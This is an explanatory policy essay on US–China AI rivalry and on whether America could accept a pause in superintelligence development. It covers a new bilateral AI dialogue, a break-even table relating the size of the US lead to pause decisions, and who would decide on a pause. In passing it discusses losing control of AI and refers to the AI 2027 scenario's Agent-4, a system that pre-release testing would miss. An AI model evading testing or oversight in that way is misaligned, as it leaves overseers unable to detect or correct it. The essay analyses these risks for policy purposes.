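Trump says Xi is "all-in" on superintelligence. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution disagrees. He says China has embraced AI but not the belief in a general intelligence that makes people redundant. ynet's *החלום הסיני, הסיוט האמריקאי*, an Israeli article that relays his view, adds that Chinese officials talk about AI mainly as a partner that will raise productivity. China's economy may be part of the reason. About 46% of its workers are in services, compared with nearly 80% in the US, so language models threaten a smaller share of Chinese jobs, and factories have more use for other kinds of AI.

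Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government's language suggests. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all say they aim to build general intelligence. People who argue that China is racing usually cite the government's 2017 plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to that plan, but China could lead in AI by having the best factories and the most users, without building a superintelligence.

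The Chinese government and Chinese AI companies have different aims, which affects the premise that China would not pause. If DeepSeek kept advancing while American companies paused, it could reach dangerous capabilities even if Beijing wanted only productivity. But a government that mainly wants productivity would give up less by accepting a limit on superintelligence, which makes an agreement seem easier to reach. An American pause could also change what Beijing wants, either by convincing it that the danger is real or by making it think China could reach superintelligence first.

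Some Chinese engineers also justify continuing by pointing to rivals close behind. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes a September blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his own specialised work within a year. He continues because he believes that if he delayed his company's model, others would keep developing AI and end his career anyway. He also writes that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

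ChinaTalk calls the comparison abhorrent, and Liu was not speaking for DeepSeek, but readers on Chinese technology forums mostly agreed with him. Like Bessent, Liu puts the harm of a rival's victory, *h* in the break-even formula, close to one, but for Liu the rival is American. If people on both sides reason this way, each side can cite the other as proof that a pause would be foolish.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

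US and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington (Xinhua, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). At the summit, the leaders agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called it an AI dialogue in its statement.

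In a speech in early November, Bessent said the work had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He said the incident channel would let either side warn the other promptly. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen.

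Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November and discussed superintelligence. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not take major military actions on its own. According to VOA, no written statement after the talks included this. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement that the other accounts do not confirm. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that the two governments still had to settle the details of the incident channel.

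The leaders therefore discussed AI by the November deadline, but these accounts do not mention a separate session where officials compared risks or testing methods. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Bessent's agenda did not include the speed of development. Testing models before release would also miss a system like Agent-4. The incident channel could still help in a situation the race models mostly leave out, where a rival may not know why the leader has stopped. If an American company shelved a system, Washington could tell Beijing what the company had found, and Chinese developers could look for the same fault. Beijing might suspect a trick, so Washington would need to include evidence. American officials might hesitate to send it, since it would reveal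 how the system works and that the US had just lost the use of it.

### Why no lead may seem large enough

Qian, who studies Chinese AI regulation at the research organisation GovAI, argued in December that American anxiety about China is more a problem of psychology than of capability. Benchmarks measure the US lead but not how large it should be. In her view, American policies for slowing China imply that a larger lead is always better.

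She thinks people count China's other strengths when they judge the gap between the two countries' best models. Some of these strengths are inputs to AI, such as talent, electricity and data. Others come after a model is built, such as sales, downloads and adoption by factories. Someone told that China is months behind on benchmarks can then reply that it has more power stations or more enthusiastic users.

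Qian cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, which found that 87 still did in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth of what American ones do, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic. A few of the researchers who leave America can matter a great deal, as the returnee who runs Moonshot does, but they would probably not change the result of a months-long pause.

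China generates about twice as much electricity as the US. Qian replies that it has less per person and that industry uses almost two-thirds of it. The per-person figure is a weak reply because a datacentre needs spare power in one place, however many people share the grid. Her better point is that China lacks the advanced chips it would need to turn more power into more AI. That holds for a short slowdown, but over the decade that Plan A covers, China might make enough chips for its electricity to become an advantage.

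She also doubts that China's government has data that gives it a decisive advantage. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and companies such as WeChat's owner keep their data to themselves. Training increasingly depends on specialised material that Chinese laboratories still have to buy.

The argument about adoption is harder to dismiss, because a country that uses a slightly worse model widely can benefit more than one that uses a better model less. Global Times reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in spring 2026. But a pause in developing stronger models would not stop American companies from selling the ones they have. If they moved computing power from research to serving customers, as one of the AI Futures Project's proposals would require, a pause could speed up American adoption.

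### How much work the lag does

If the length of the lag matters to officials, some lead should be long enough for them to accept a pause. Suppose they want to have a lead of *m* months after a pause of *d* months, and each month of the pause shortens the lead by *c* months. They then need a starting lead of *m* + *c*·*d* months. If they want a six-month lead after a three-month pause and *c* is one, they need nine months, which is less than Trump's estimate of a year. For an official who wants to keep the whole lead, *m* equals the lead itself, so any pause that shortens it is unacceptable, however far behind China is.

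The best argument against a slowdown is that intelligence about China is uncertain and the US might never recover a lost lead. US officials don't know what every Chinese laboratory is doing, and American analysts underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb. If AI starts to build better AI, a rival that gets ahead by a few weeks might stay ahead. On this view, officials should want a much larger lead than benchmarks suggest they need.

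The table applies this reply to a three-month pause that shortens the lead by three months. It assumes that the pause would remove a quarter of the risk of losing control, that China would stay ahead if it ever got ahead, and that a permanent Chinese lead would be as bad as losing control. The errors in officials' estimates of the lead follow a bell curve, with about two-thirds no larger than the typical error shown. The last column gives the risk of losing control above which the pause is worthwhile under the break-even formula.

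| Estimated lead | Typical error | Chance that China is ahead after the pause | Pause if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 months | 23% | 54% |
| 9 months | 4 months | 7% | 22% |
| 12 months | 4 months | 1% | 5% |
| 6 months | 8 months | 35% | 69% |
| 12 months | 8 months | 13% | 37% |
| 24 months | 8 months | Under 1% | 2% |

Uncertainty raises the lead a cautious official should want, but only up to a limit. With the smaller error, doubling the lead from six months to 12 cuts the risk needed to justify a pause from more than half to about one in 20. Sacks put China six to nine months behind, and Trump put it a year behind. If they agree about everything else, they should have rather different views about a short pause, yet both oppose slowing down.

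An official could avoid this conclusion by pointing to a secret project. If there is a 5% chance that China has a hidden system as capable as the best American one, no lead over its known models can reduce the chance of being overtaken below 5%. This would explain why a longer lead never reassures anyone. But because a longer lead wouldn't reduce this danger, the US would need better intelligence or inspections instead. More chip controls would help only if they kept chips from the secret project.

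Qian's case also has a gap, because China's measured lag has not exceeded 14 months since 2023 and nobody has seen how the US government would behave with a three-year lead. Officials may be willing to slow down at a lead the US has never reached. They may also have a threshold they prefer not to name, since naming it would amount to a promise to slow down once the US reached it.

The Trump administration's conduct is hard to reconcile with the claim that only the lead over China matters. It restricts most advanced chips but has allowed China to buy some, including Nvidia's H200, under licence, according to VOA. It may have had good commercial or diplomatic reasons, but it was willing to give up some of the American advantage for something else. Trump also sees AI as driving the stock market, according to AP. Rivalry with China may also be the easiest reason to give for a policy. "Attach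 the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer.

Some officials seem to oppose a slowdown mainly because they think the danger is low, dislike regulation or fear China. China's lag seems to be only a supporting reason for them, so a new estimate of it would probably not change their minds.

### Who would decide

The United States has no equivalent of the Oversight Committee that votes on Agent-4 in *AI 2027*. If a company found a system like Agent-4 today, its executives would make the first decision, as OpenAI's did in September. The president could then press them to stop or continue, and might use the Defense Production Act to go further.

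This could make a pause easier or harder than in the story. OpenBrain's committee splits 6–4, so persuading one member could produce a tie, and the members who want to stop are heard. A president who decides alone, as Arneson thought Truman had, can ignore people who want to stop. But he can also reverse himself quickly, without needing a majority. Trump went from "hoax" to "I don't mind guardrails" in less than two months.

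Whoever made the decision would depend on the company for most of the facts. OpenBrain's committee has the safety team's memo, whereas the accord relies on auditors that companies choose to admit and does not create a government team that could judge a probe result. AP quotes Nat Purser, whose institute favours compulsory audits, as saying that more powerful models are harder to oversee. An official who knew a lot about China's chips but very little about the American system might easily give China more weight than the evidence deserved.

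Public pressure is already stronger than it was when Vance answered Douthat. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's briefing, cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, so many of them may have been thinking about electricity bills and local construction rather than losing control of AI.

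Some prominent people have also changed their emphasis. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Trump that America must win "the AI War". In November 2026, as Meta's chief AI officer, he warned in an essay that people might not keep control of a superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari shared the essay and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

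The new Congress will be able to issue subpoenas without Trump's agreement, and its members have already promised investigations. Subpoenas and public anger help bring about a vote to slow down in only one of the scenario's two endings. A real investigation could force a company to disclose its warning signs, but to make the company stop, Congress would still need either Trump's signature on a law or enough Republican votes to override his veto.
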